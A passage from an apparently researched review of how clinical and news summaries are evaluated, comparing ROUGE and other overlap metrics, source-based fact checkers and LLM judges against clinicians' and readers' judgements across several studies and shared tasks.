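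| System | Rank by ROUGE | Rank by PIO agreement | Rank by preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Spearman's coefficient measures how closely two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems, then

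$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For ROUGE and PIO agreement, the squared rank differences add up to 58, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 348/210, or −0.66. ROUGE therefore tended to reverse the annotators' order. For ROUGE and preference, the sum is 34 and ρ is 0.03, so the two rankings have almost no relation. People ranked ITTC-1 first on both PIO agreement and preference, but it came fifth on ROUGE. They ranked SciSpace last, but it came second on ROUGE.

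BERTScore ranked the six systems almost exactly as ROUGE did (0.94), so matching words by meaning did not help. Similarly, in *MAPLE* (2026), a study of medical summaries organised by topic, replacing ROUGE-1 with a comparison of meaning gave credit for paraphrases but left the ranking of eleven models nearly unchanged (0.95). Agreement between ROUGE and BERTScore is weak evidence that a ranking is right, since both compare the candidate summary with the same reference.

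Wang and colleagues' own proposed metric came closest to the PIO ranking (0.94). It uses software to extract the phrases that describe the population, intervention and outcome, then calculates the share of the reference's phrases that the candidate also contains. This is a form of recall, so additions cannot lower it. That may have helped it match the ranking, but the metric also measures almost exactly what the annotators had to judge.

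With only six systems, two unrelated rankings would still have a correlation of −0.66 or lower about once in 11 comparisons. The preference ranking was also unstable. When the researchers resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original.

Both groups of people judged the candidates against the reference, so they gave no credit for supported additions, and an annotator could have counted an extra outcome as a disagreement. The study shows that ROUGE can misrank systems even when agreement with the reference is the goal, but it does not show that additions caused the misranking.

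### News summaries and the arrival of GPT-3

Research on news shows more clearly what happens when the models are trained differently. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 that worked from a short instruction with two other models, BRIO and T0. BRIO had been trained on the standard datasets' reference summaries, and T0 had been trained on many tasks, including some of the same datasets. Readers saw all three summaries of an article and picked the best, with ties allowed.

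| | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' choice as best, CNN | 58% | 36% | 8% |
| ROUGE-L, CNN | 24.7 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| Readers' choice as best, BBC | 57% | 20% | 30% |
| ROUGE-L, BBC | 20.6 | 41.0 | 35.8 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3, but it had the lowest ROUGE-L score for both outlets. Earlier research had suggested that a lead of five or more ROUGE points predicted people's preferences fairly reliably. Here BRIO scored higher than GPT-3 by about 7 points for one outlet and 20 for the other. Readers judged summaries of 100 recent articles from each outlet, while the ROUGE scores came from 500 older articles, so the two rankings cover the same models but are based on different summaries.

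GPT-3's summaries were longer than BRIO's and, according to Goyal and colleagues, covered more of the article in less specific terms. They averaged about 68 words on CNN articles, against 58 for BRIO, and 28 words on BBC articles, against 20. As a rough estimate from the F1 formula, if GPT-3 had matched as many reference words as BRIO and its extra words had matched nothing, it would have scored about 2.6 points lower than BRIO on CNN and 6 points lower on BBC. Most of the gap must therefore come from GPT-3 matching fewer reference words, because it phrased things differently or chose different facts. Unlike BRIO, it had not learned how the references were phrased or which facts they included.

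Those references were poor examples to learn from. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2024), had annotators rate the references alongside summaries from ten LLMs and two fine-tuned models. For BBC articles, the annotators considered only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries from the best GPT-3 model. The dataset's creators had used each article's opening sentence as the reference and the rest as the source, so the reference could easily contain facts missing from the source. Many discharge summaries also contain facts missing from the source text.

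Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by average ROUGE-L and by the annotators' ratings of relevance. Kendall's coefficient for the two rankings was 0.72 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles but only 0.30 for the BBC articles. ROUGE-L also correlated negatively with faithfulness on the BBC articles (−0.27).

Even where ROUGE-L correlated well with human ratings overall, its errors followed a pattern, favouring the fine-tuned models over LLMs that people rated more highly. When Zhang and colleagues compared only the LLMs, a ROUGE-L difference of more than 0.05 usually corresponded to better human ratings. We would expect this if ROUGE penalises a whole class of models for departing from the references' style and content. The models in these studies are several generations old, but the reason for the error doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

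### Summaries that add explanation on purpose

A lay summary tells non-experts what a technical article found, so it usually has to give background that the article's own readers would not need. To supply this background, Goldsack, Scarton and Lin (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond*, had a model answer four questions of the kind that the journal *eLife* asks its authors before an editor or hired writer drafts the lay summary. The model answered as if it were the article's author, and the questions included what a complete newcomer would need to know and who might benefit from the findings. It then wrote the summary from the article and these answers. For comparison, the same model wrote a summary from a single instruction.

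In one study, researchers calculated ROUGE scores for summaries of 241 biomedical articles, using *eLife*'s own lay summaries as references. For each model, four people with no biomedical experience compared the two versions of 20 summaries and chose the more useful version of each.

| Model | ROUGE-1, one stage | ROUGE-1, two stages | People preferred two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.7 | 35.1 | 20% |
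| Mistral 7B | 44.0 | 44.6 | 25% |
| Mixtral | 45.6 | 45.5 | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.6 | 44.9 | 65% |
| DBRX | 44.8 | 44.2 | 70% |

ROUGE-1 matched the readers' preference between the methods only for Phi-2, the smallest model. For the three largest, readers preferred the two-stage summaries, although their ROUGE-1 scores were level or slightly lower. The differences in score were under one point, so ROUGE penalised the two-stage summaries little, if at all. This may be because the references also contain background, since *eLife*'s writers work from authors' answers to the same questions.

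The samples were small. Coin tosses would equal or beat even the best result, 14 wins in 20 for DBRX, about 6% of the time. The two-stage prompt also included guidance on length, language and structure, so readers may have liked something other than the added background. Some of that background may have come from the model's general knowledge rather than the article. A strict source-based check would classify such material as unsupported even if it was correct and what a lay reader needed.

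### Where the rankings agree

Some recent evidence favours word overlap. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge...*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had six open models summarise the Russian-language health records of 30 patients for radiologists about to describe an abdominal CT scan. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, agreed on ratings from 1 to 5 for each summary. A high rating for redundancy meant the summary contained only necessary information.

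| Model | ROUGE-1 | Relevance | Completeness | Redundancy (5 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 3.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.37 | 3.57 | 3.87 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 3.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.34 | 3.27 | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.32 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 3.17 |

ROUGE-1 and relevance ranked the six models in the same order except for one swap between adjacent models, a rank correlation of 0.94. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree this well less than 1% of the time. ROUGE-1's correlation with completeness was 0.77. Borisov and colleagues nevertheless considered automatic metrics poorly suited to their task, partly because a single score can't show which criterion a summary fails.

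However, they had no ideal summaries to use as references, so they computed ROUGE against the patient's record. This removes the penalty on supported additions, because a fact copied from the record matches the reference. The records were 2,000 to 4,600 words long, so including more of their wording would almost always raise F1. The result shows that word overlap can rank models well when the comparison text contains everything a model could properly add. It is only weak evidence about overlap with a clinician's much shorter summary.

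Comparing summaries with the record did not make ROUGE good at detecting fabrication either. The radiologists also marked whether each summary contained information absent from the record. If the published scale is the right way round, 90% of summaries from the model with the highest ROUGE-1 score did, compared with 60% from the model with the lowest. A penalty for extra content can still be fair, since the radiologists rated Llama 3.2 3B's summaries the most complete but among the most cluttered.

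Stronger support for reference-based metrics comes from "Discharge Me!", a 2024 contest. Entrants wrote two sections of the discharge summary, the hospital course and the patient's instructions, for admissions to a Boston hospital. The organisers averaged eight metrics, including BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, BERTScore and MEDCON (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*). Six clinicians then reviewed the work of the six highest-scoring teams and ranked them in exactly the same order, a match that unrelated rankings would produce one time in 720.

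The rankings matched less closely within each section. The clinicians' ranking for patient instructions had a correlation of 0.77 with the overall automatic ranking, but their ranking for the hospital course had a correlation of only 0.37. The team aehrc came first for instructions and last for the hospital course, a difference that averaging the two sections concealed.

Two features of the contest made it easier for the metrics and the clinicians to agree. First, the clinicians judged completeness by whether a candidate captured the important information in the reference, so they had no reason to reward a supported addition under that heading. Second, at least five of the six teams had trained their models on discharge summaries from the contest's dataset. The entries, like the LLMs that Zhang and colleagues compared with one another, were therefore probably similar enough that any bias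 against added content affected them all about equally. Including a model that worked from a general instruction would have tested the metrics harder.

### What contests reward

When a contest ranks entries by overlap, developers have a reason to raise overlap by any means. The MSLR entries show one way this can happen. Wang and colleagues found that some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries. Up to 90% of the long repeated phrases also occurred in the training summaries, but almost none occurred in the abstracts the systems were meant to summarise. One example was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". Such a phrase will often match the reference, but it also states a finding, which may be wrong for the review in question.

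WisPerMed, the winning system in "Discharge Me!", ranked several models by overall score and, for each patient, used the text from the highest-ranked model that had written between 100 and 180 words. The team chose this rule after finding that longer texts were often repetitive or contained hallucinations, so there was a clinical argument for it. But the rule also applies to patients whose complicated stay needs a longer account.

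Entrants to MultiClinSum, a 2025 contest in summarising published case reports, optimised for the metrics more directly. Rodríguez-Ortega, Rodríguez-López and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of MultiClinSum Task at BioASQ 2025*, report that one team used a "judge" model to repeatedly refine another model's summarising prompt to maximise ROUGE. The final prompt included an instruction to stay close to the source's wording. Another team, MaLei, monitored ROUGE-L and BERTScore while refining its prompt, and regenerated some summaries to make them more concise.

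*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Spanish Clinical Case Report Summarization* (Grazhdanski, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model was trained on 500 pairs of case reports and summaries, with ROUGE-L and BERTScore as rewards, and won the Spanish section with a ROUGE-L of 0.29. Training on such rewards does not teach a model to distinguish a supported addition from a fabrication, because neither matches the reference.

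Shorter summaries do not always get higher overlap scores, however. MaLei had the highest ROUGE score in English, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.25, which implies that its summaries were about half as long as the references. Its F1 was 0.31, so the break-even rule suggests that extra text would have raised the score if more than about 15% of that text matched the references. The rankings also depended on the metric. MaLei came fifth of eight teams on BERTScore, and the team that came first on BERTScore was third on ROUGE.

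*Overview of BioASQ 2026* gives the LLM judge's scores for the two leading teams in each language. In English, the team with the higher ROUGE-1 (0.44 against 0.38) scored lower on completeness (0.83 against 0.94) and slightly lower on faithfulness (0.73 against 0.76). The team with the higher ROUGE-1 also scored lower on completeness in Spanish, Dutch and Russian, but higher in Catalan, Italian, Romanian, German and Swedish. The judge was a small open model, so its scores are limited evidence of clinical quality, but they show that a developer who looked only at ROUGE would sometimes choose the summary that the judge scored as less complete.

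The Kenya Clinical Reasoning Challenge, a 2025 contest, required models to answer written cases as Kenyan clinicians had, and the organisers scored the answers with ROUGE. Entrants openly complained about the metric. In the forum post *Challenging ROUGE*, mail_liw (2025) reported that the contest's starter program, which only summarised the case, scored 0.30, while a model tuned to give structured clinical reasoning scored 0.28. Another entrant scored about 0.40 with answers limited to 128 tokens, but 0.33 after raising the limit to allow answers as long as the clinicians' longer ones.

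These are the entrants' own accounts, and no clinician graded the answers to confirm that the lower-scoring ones were better. The longer answers may have contained padding, or advice that a nurse in a rural clinic could not use. Even so, a developer in the second entrant's position would have a clear incentive to restore the limit.

mail_liw proposed replacing ROUGE with BERTScore, which would have given credit for different wording but not for sound reasoning that the reference lacked. The organisers consulted experts and kept ROUGE because it was simple, widely used and easy to interpret, and because a new metric would have needed a lot of testing. They said that they would do more benchmarking of metrics before starting future contests.

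## Experiments on checking additions against the patient's record

Unlike ROUGE, a source-based check compares the candidate summary with the patient's record. In the pneumonia example, it can accept the potassium result, which the laboratory recorded, and reject the warfarin prescription if no document mentions one. Researchers have built several checks of this kind for clinical text, and the better ones agree with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with each other. But the checks differ in whether they accept inferred additions, and most are poor at detecting omissions.

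### How a source-based check works

FairSumEval includes a simple check of whether the notes support a fact. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller, five-step version for hospital-course summaries.

1. A language model splits the candidate into atomic facts, each written as a simple sentence.
2. The model splits every note in the patient's record in the same way, and the software stores the results in a searchable database with the date and type of each note.
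3. For each candidate fact, the software retrieves the facts from the record that are closest to it in meaning or wording, up to a limit of 50.
4. An LLM judge compares the candidate fact with the retrieved ones. It labels the fact "supported", "not supported" (the record contradicts it or supports only part of it) or "not addressed" (the record does not mention it).
5. The software reports the share of facts with each label and the judge's reasons.

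The main result is a form of precision, with the source in place of the reference:

$$\text{support rate} = \frac{\text{candidate facts that the source supports}}{\text{facts in the candidate}}$$

One summary that Chung and colleagues checked described a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts. The judge found support for 27 of the summary's 30 facts. It rejected the statement that staff had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes listed a procedure as the reason. It labelled his vomiting "not addressed" because no retrieved note mentioned it.

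In the heart failure example, the record supports both of candidate A's facts and all five of candidate B's, so each has a support rate of 1.00. Candidate C has three supported facts and two about a pacemaker the patient never received, so its rate is 0.60. Scoring by support rate penalises C heavily for its false addition and no longer penalises B for its true one. But A ties with B even though it omits the discharge and the kidney warning.

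The first step can introduce errors. When one summary listed several tests and then their combined findings, the model extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. A judge would be right to reject that claim, but it was not really in the summary.

### How closely the checks agree with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested their system on two hospital-course summaries for each of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, one by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. They divided the summaries into 13,290 statements, using both atomic facts and whole sentences. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, and the majority label became the standard, with further review of disputed cases. The table gives the results for the machine-written summaries.

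| Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The paper's abstract compares the 92.7% with the 88.5%, which mixes the two units. The system did about as well as a clinician on atomic facts and better on sentences. Both comparisons favour the system slightly, because a majority label is more consistent than one person's, and because VeriFact's figures are the best from many settings tried on the same data. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) says that a 2026 paper by Chung and colleagues reports 93.2% agreement for a checker of this kind.

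High overall agreement is weak evidence of agreement on disputed additions, since the record supported most of the machine-written statements. Among the atomic facts that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", agreement was only 34%. If two clinicians agree and the third does not, one of the three possible pairs matches, which gives 33%, so the figure suggests that when one clinician rejected a statement, the other two often accepted it. A hospital with a single reviewer would get a different list of unsupported additions depending on the reviewer.

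The check also depends on how much of the record the software searches. Agreement improved as the software retrieved more facts and had not levelled off at 50, and searching the whole record worked better than searching only the current admission. If the search misses an old letter about warfarin, a true addition about the drug will look like a fabrication. The system treats everything in the record as true, so a mistake that staff copied from note to note would count as support for the same mistake in a summary.

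*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedVAL, which grades a whole text against its input. Twelve physicians reviewed 840 machine-written outputs from six tasks, including radiology impressions and consultation notes. They listed the errors and gave each output a risk level from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk). The outputs contained many errors because the researchers had instructed the models to introduce inconsistencies of varying severity.

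The researchers then trained language models to do the grading without using the physicians' labels. One model wrote a clean output and a corrupted one, and another estimated how badly each departed from the input. The researchers kept only the pairs for which these estimates closely matched the intended severity. Across five models, training raised the average F1 for identifying unsafe outputs from 66% to 83%. Most of this gain came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 15% to 81%. The average for the other four rose from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, fell from 86% to 85%. All five are now well behind the best models, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do the grading.

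DocLens, which CHAI recommends, has the summariser cite source sentences for each statement. A judge then decides whether the cited sentences together support the statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that pass, so a true statement with a missing or wrong citation fails. This happened with GPT-3.5, which often gave no citations unless the prompt contained an example.

The other DocLens scores compare the candidate with the reference. *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) justifies using claim precision to measure conciseness by assuming that the reference contains only important information. But even if that is true, the reference can still leave out other important information, as the audits found.

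The DocLens study with medical experts tested only completeness. When DocLens and ROUGE-L recall disagreed about which of two outputs was more complete, DocLens correlated with the experts' scores at 0.79 for examination sections and 0.73 for assessments and plans, compared with 0.33 and −0.39 for ROUGE-L recall. The experts judged completeness against the reference, so these results do not support penalising additions.

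### Copied text and faithful text

Earlier source-based metrics calculated a similarity or a probability instead of using an LLM to judge the summary. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) tested several of them on 29 summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV. A model that predates current LLMs wrote the summaries. Six clinicians compared the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and actions in each summary with the notes from the stay. They found errors in 18% of these elements: 11% had incorrect details, 3% lacked an important detail, and 4% did not appear in the notes.

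Most of the errors therefore involved something the notes mentioned. One summary said a patient was taking azithromycin to prevent an infection, when it was for a suspected infection. A check that only looked for the drug's name in the notes would have passed this sentence.

For each of the 245 sentences, Adams and colleagues compared each metric's score with the share of elements that clinicians had marked as wrong. Of the standard metrics, BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a sentence given passages from the source, correlated best with the clinicians' judgements, at 0.54. Metrics generally did better when given a few closely matched source sentences than when given as much of the record as fit in their input. With the longer input, one version's correlation fell to −0.17. No metric was good at detecting missing details.

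Much of the apparent success came from rewarding copied text. On the quarter of sentences that copied least from the notes, BARTScore's correlation dropped to 0.30, while versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. Copying is an unreliable sign of accuracy. The model copied "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, and a clinician marked it as a critical error because the patient was by then gravely ill. A metric that rewards copying will also tend to give lower scores to additions that interpret the record. It would lower the scores of doctors' summaries too, since 88% of their words came from the notes, compared with 95% for the model.

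### Strict checks penalise inference

A source-based check that accepts only what the record states brings back the original penalty for additions inferred from it. If a patient's creatinine doubled and then recovered, the check rejects "acute kidney injury, now resolved" just as it rejects the invented warfarin.

Doctors' own notes can score lower than AI-written ones under such a check. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to measure how much of each note the transcript supported in the PriMock57 consultations. The figure was 97.1% for a basic AI scribe (software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation) and 92.2% for the doctors. The researchers, who work for the scribe company Corti, take this as a sign that doctors condense and interpret. Doctors may also have added information that nobody said aloud, and the measuring model made some mistakes.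 Whatever the causes, training a model to maximise this score would teach it to write less like a doctor.

Other studies also classify inferences as errors. MedVAL counts a suggested diagnosis or follow-up as a hallucination if it is outside the input, although a physician could still grade the output as carrying no risk. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, the faults reviewers listed included inferences that a symptom had resolved or that a patient had not taken their medication. It is reasonable to reject these two inferences. For example, a patient who stops reporting nausea may have recovered or may have stopped using the app.

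### One set of notes, two judges

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much the treatment of inference changes hallucination results. They had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultation transcripts across a range of specialties, then had two versions of an LLM judge split each note into claims and look for hallucinations. They told the strict judge to flag any claim that the conversation did not state explicitly. They let the inference-aware judge also accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw.

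The strict judge flagged 35.2% of claims in the average note, the inference-aware judge flagged 9.1%, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. The researchers sort claims into tiers, and the table shows how the two judges treated each tier.

| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Strict judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Accepts | Accepts |
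| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Flags | Accepts |
| 2b. Drug name | Glucophage (a brand) | Metformin (the same drug) | Flags | Accepts |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain, takes antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Flags | Accepts |
| 4. Overreach | Nothing about colorectal cancer | Family history of colorectal cancer | Flags | Flags |
| 5. Contradiction | Allergic only to penicillin | Allergic to sulfonamides | Flags | Flags |

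Tiers 1 and 2 are supported, tier 3 is inferred, and tiers 4 and 5 are unsupported. The strict judge wrongly flagged rewordings, such as "emesis" where the patient had said "vomiting", as ROUGE also does. It also wrongly flagged diagnoses that the doctor had not named. In the paper's worked example, the judges disagreed about ten claims, five of them rewordings and five inferences. The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore overstates the effect of accepting inferences alone.

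The two judges also differed in more than their instructions. Unlike the strict judge, the inference-aware judge could look up medical terms and drug names in a knowledge base, and it compared each claim with facts from every section of the note. For example, it could connect a penicillin allergy recorded under "subjective" with a choice of antibiotic under "plan".

A cleaner experiment shows that instructions alone can greatly change how many suspected errors a model upholds. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and used a language model to search the 565 resulting notes for errors. They then had a model uphold or reject 1,295 of the suspected errors. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any that it could defensibly refute. The same model, with the same evidence and settings, upheld 79.0% when given a lenient instruction.

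The close match between the judge's 9.1% and the annotators' 10.4% doesn't show that they flagged the same claims. At these rates, the judge would flag 91 of 1,000 claims and the annotators 104. They would disagree about only 13 claims if the annotators flagged all of the judge's 91, but about 195 if the two sets didn't overlap. Vachhani and colleagues compare the rates but do not report agreement on individual claims. They also work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits from a standard that finds fewer hallucinations.

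They conclude that the inference-aware judge is no more likely to accept real fabrications, because both judges rejected the examples in tiers 4 and 5. But neither the colorectal cancer nor the sulfonamide allergy appears in the sample note that the worked example is supposed to describe. A better test would be to plant subtle false claims in the notes and count how many each judge accepted.

The sample note contains a good candidate for such a test. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". One pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, so the note implies that he smoked a pack a day, which he never said. At half a pack a day the figure would be 7.5, and at two packs it would be 30. Doctors use pack-years for decisions such as whom to screen for lung cancer. The inference-aware rules do not settle whether the phrase is acceptable.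 It looks like a translation into medical language, which they allow, but it adds a quantity that the patient did not give.

### Where inference ends

Vachhani and colleagues argue that writing a clinical note requires interpretation. Their sample patient takes ibuprofen every day, often without food, and has burning pain after meals and at night. His father had ulcers, and the doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes them. Without a working diagnosis in the note, the next reader would have to repeat the reasoning. If evaluations penalise that reasoning, developers may remove it, leaving notes that are faithful to the transcript but less useful.

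The argument for a stricter standard is that a note also records what the clinician did and concluded. In the transcript, the doctor orders tests but names no diagnosis. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without the "likely" used in the tier table, so a later reader could take it as the doctor's firm conclusion. The note also includes advice to consider referral to a gastroenterologist if the symptoms persist. The inference-aware judge accepted this because guidelines recommend it, but the doctor never mentioned a referral, so the note misreports the consultation even if the advice is medically sound.

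The two standards conflict most clearly over physical examinations. The sample note begins its examination findings with "Alert, in no acute distress", which nobody says in the transcript. The inference-aware judge accepted it as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript gives no vital signs. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues count it as a failure when a scribe writes up a telephone consultation as though the doctor had examined the patient, which two of the three products did. In one call the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash.

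Fox and colleagues' reviewing models could dismiss a suspected error if the statement was a defensible inference or followed a documentation convention, but the telephone examinations still counted as failures. The sample patient's doctor was in the room and pressed on his abdomen, so the doctor could see whether he was alert and in distress, whereas nobody could see the rash over the telephone. One reasonable limit is to accept a standard phrase only when the clinician could observe what it describes. To apply this rule, a judge needs to know how the consultation took place, which a transcript may not make clear.

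This limit would not resolve the dispute over diagnoses and plans. Fox and colleagues do not call either standard correct, and argue that an error rate is meaningful only when reported with the method that produced it. In their data, the share of sampled notes with at least one verified failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. They also found that their strict standard discards real errors. A physician on the research team reviewed nine suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine real.

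The practical way to evaluate additions is to count inferred statements separately from supported and unsupported ones. A hospital that wants the software to suggest diagnoses can then accept the inferred statements, and one that wants a plain record of the consultation can reject them, without repeating the evaluation.

### Judges notice false additions but miss omissions

Another weakness of the support rate is that a model can raise it by writing less. In the earlier comparison of two models, suppose the source supports every fact that matches the reference. The imitator then has 17 supported facts out of 20, a rate of 0.85, and the thorough model has 29 out of 30, or 0.97. This corrects the incorrect ranking produced by fact F1. But a third model that wrote only five facts, all supported, would score 1.00 and rank above both.

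An LLM judge could in principle correct for this by marking down incomplete notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether judges do so. Their audit had found material discrepancies in every reference note, so they repaired the notes before using them as clean examples. They then made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

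The judge read the transcript and one note at a time. The researchers measured how often it scored the flawed note lower than the clean one. Ties counted as half, so a judge that guessed would score 0.5. They tried eight designs, varying whether the judge checked accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times.

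The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs scored similarly with a judge from a different model family, at 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

A hospital has no clean copy to compare a note with, so the judge has to decide whether to flag the one note it is given. The two designs that caught the most omissions flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Fox and colleagues explain that an omission, unlike a false addition, leaves the judge no sentence to compare with the transcript.

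All the added content in this test was wrong, so the pairs do not directly show how judges treat true additions. The clean notes give some indirect evidence, because many were clinicians' notes to which the researchers had added missing facts from the transcript. Judges that checked only accuracy flagged 1.5% to 8.9% of the clean notes. This suggests they seldom flag supported additions, but they also barely penalise a model for leaving those additions out.

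Changing the judge's instructions helped little. One version told the judge that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered its score on omissions from 0.52 to 0.51, and asking it to report omissions raised the score to only 0.56. Allowing one of the ordinary judges to reason at greater length raised its score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes.

### Listing the source's facts first

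The method that worked better replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with many specific ones.

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and poorly supported facts, then grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

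An automatic prompt optimiser independently found a similar procedure, which a model carries out in a single call when it can reason at enough length. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight ordinary judges. The last two columns give the scores on pairs of notes, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Pairs: omissions | Pairs: added or altered content |
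|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.67 | 0.98 |

For critical omissions, detection rises to 39.7% with the pipeline and 58.9% with the single call. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can go straight to it, while the single call returns only a score. The single call costs about five cents a note, roughly a tenth of the pipeline's cost when there is one note per consultation. The pipeline detects false additions poorly because it looks only for facts from the transcript. It would need a separate support check to catch them.

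The fourth step makes a large difference. The list has about 38 facts, so omitting one, even a critical one, lowers the share present by less than three percentage points, which can be hard to distinguish from the small gaps in ordinary notes. On held-out notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while applying a threshold to the average of the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate (2.1%).

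A list of the source's facts also breaks the tie in the heart failure example. Suppose the list contains the three facts in the reference and the two about the kidneys. Candidate A includes 2/5 of them, B includes 5/5 and C includes 3/5. Combined with the support rates of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.60, these scores rank B first, credit it for the kidney warning and still penalise C for the pacemaker. They do not penalise a candidate for copying out the whole record, because that would need a separate judgement of relevance.

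The severity grades are less certain than the verdicts. A physician on the team reviewed ten of the missing facts that had triggered a flag and at first agreed that one was critical. After seeing more context, they agreed that six were, and they considered all ten clinically important. Both methods also did poorly when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. The single call flagged four of 57 such notes and the pipeline flagged none, though a reader of the whole note would still find the information.

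The alarm thresholds did not carry over to notes from the commercial scribes. The single call flags any note that scores below ten. In the main test it gave a ten to at least 90% of the clean notes, but it gave a ten to only 56% of the commercial notes with no verified error. A hospital would have to set a new threshold using a sample of its own notes that clinicians had checked against the recordings.

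## Reader studies: whether clinicians want the added content

Checking a summary against its source can confirm that a patient's potassium fell to 2.9, but it can't establish whether the general practitioner needs to know. To find out what readers want, researchers have asked clinicians to compare or rate whole summaries. The clinicians liked summaries that left out less, but they marked down padding. Few researchers examined additions separately, so most of the evidence about them is indirect.

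### Ten physicians compare two summaries

In a study released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, Van Veen and colleagues used automatic metrics to pick the best of eight language models. They chose GPT-4, now several generations old, with examples of experts' summaries in its prompt. Ten physicians then compared its summaries with those the experts wrote. Five radiologists read impressions, and five hospital doctors read problem lists and shortened versions of patients' questions. For each task, all five readers saw the same 100 source texts, each with two unlabelled summaries in random order.

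The readers answered three questions about each pair on a five-point scale:

- Completeness: which summary captures more of the important information?
- Correctness: which includes less false information?
- Conciseness: which contains less unimportant information?

In this design, a supported addition counts in the summary's favour on completeness if the reader thinks it important, and against the summary on conciseness if not.

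Readers preferred the model's summary in 36% of responses and the expert's in 19%, and judged the two equivalent in the other 45%. They rated the model's summaries as more complete on all three tasks, although the lengths were similar (47 tokens against 44 for radiology, 15 against 14 for patients' questions, and 29 against 27 for problem lists). In one problem list, the model included low blood pressure and anaemia, which the expert had missed. Both additions would have lowered the model's ROUGE score.

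ROUGE and BLEU could not have reproduced the readers' preference for the model in any of these pairs, because the expert's summary is the reference and so automatically gets the maximum score. This is a problem whenever researchers use such a metric to test whether a model has overtaken clinicians.

The similar lengths also limit what the study shows about additions. When two summaries are equally long, the one with something extra has usually left out something else. The readers were therefore mostly judging which facts the writer had selected, rather than whether a longer summary with more facts would have been better still.

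### What the weak correlations measured

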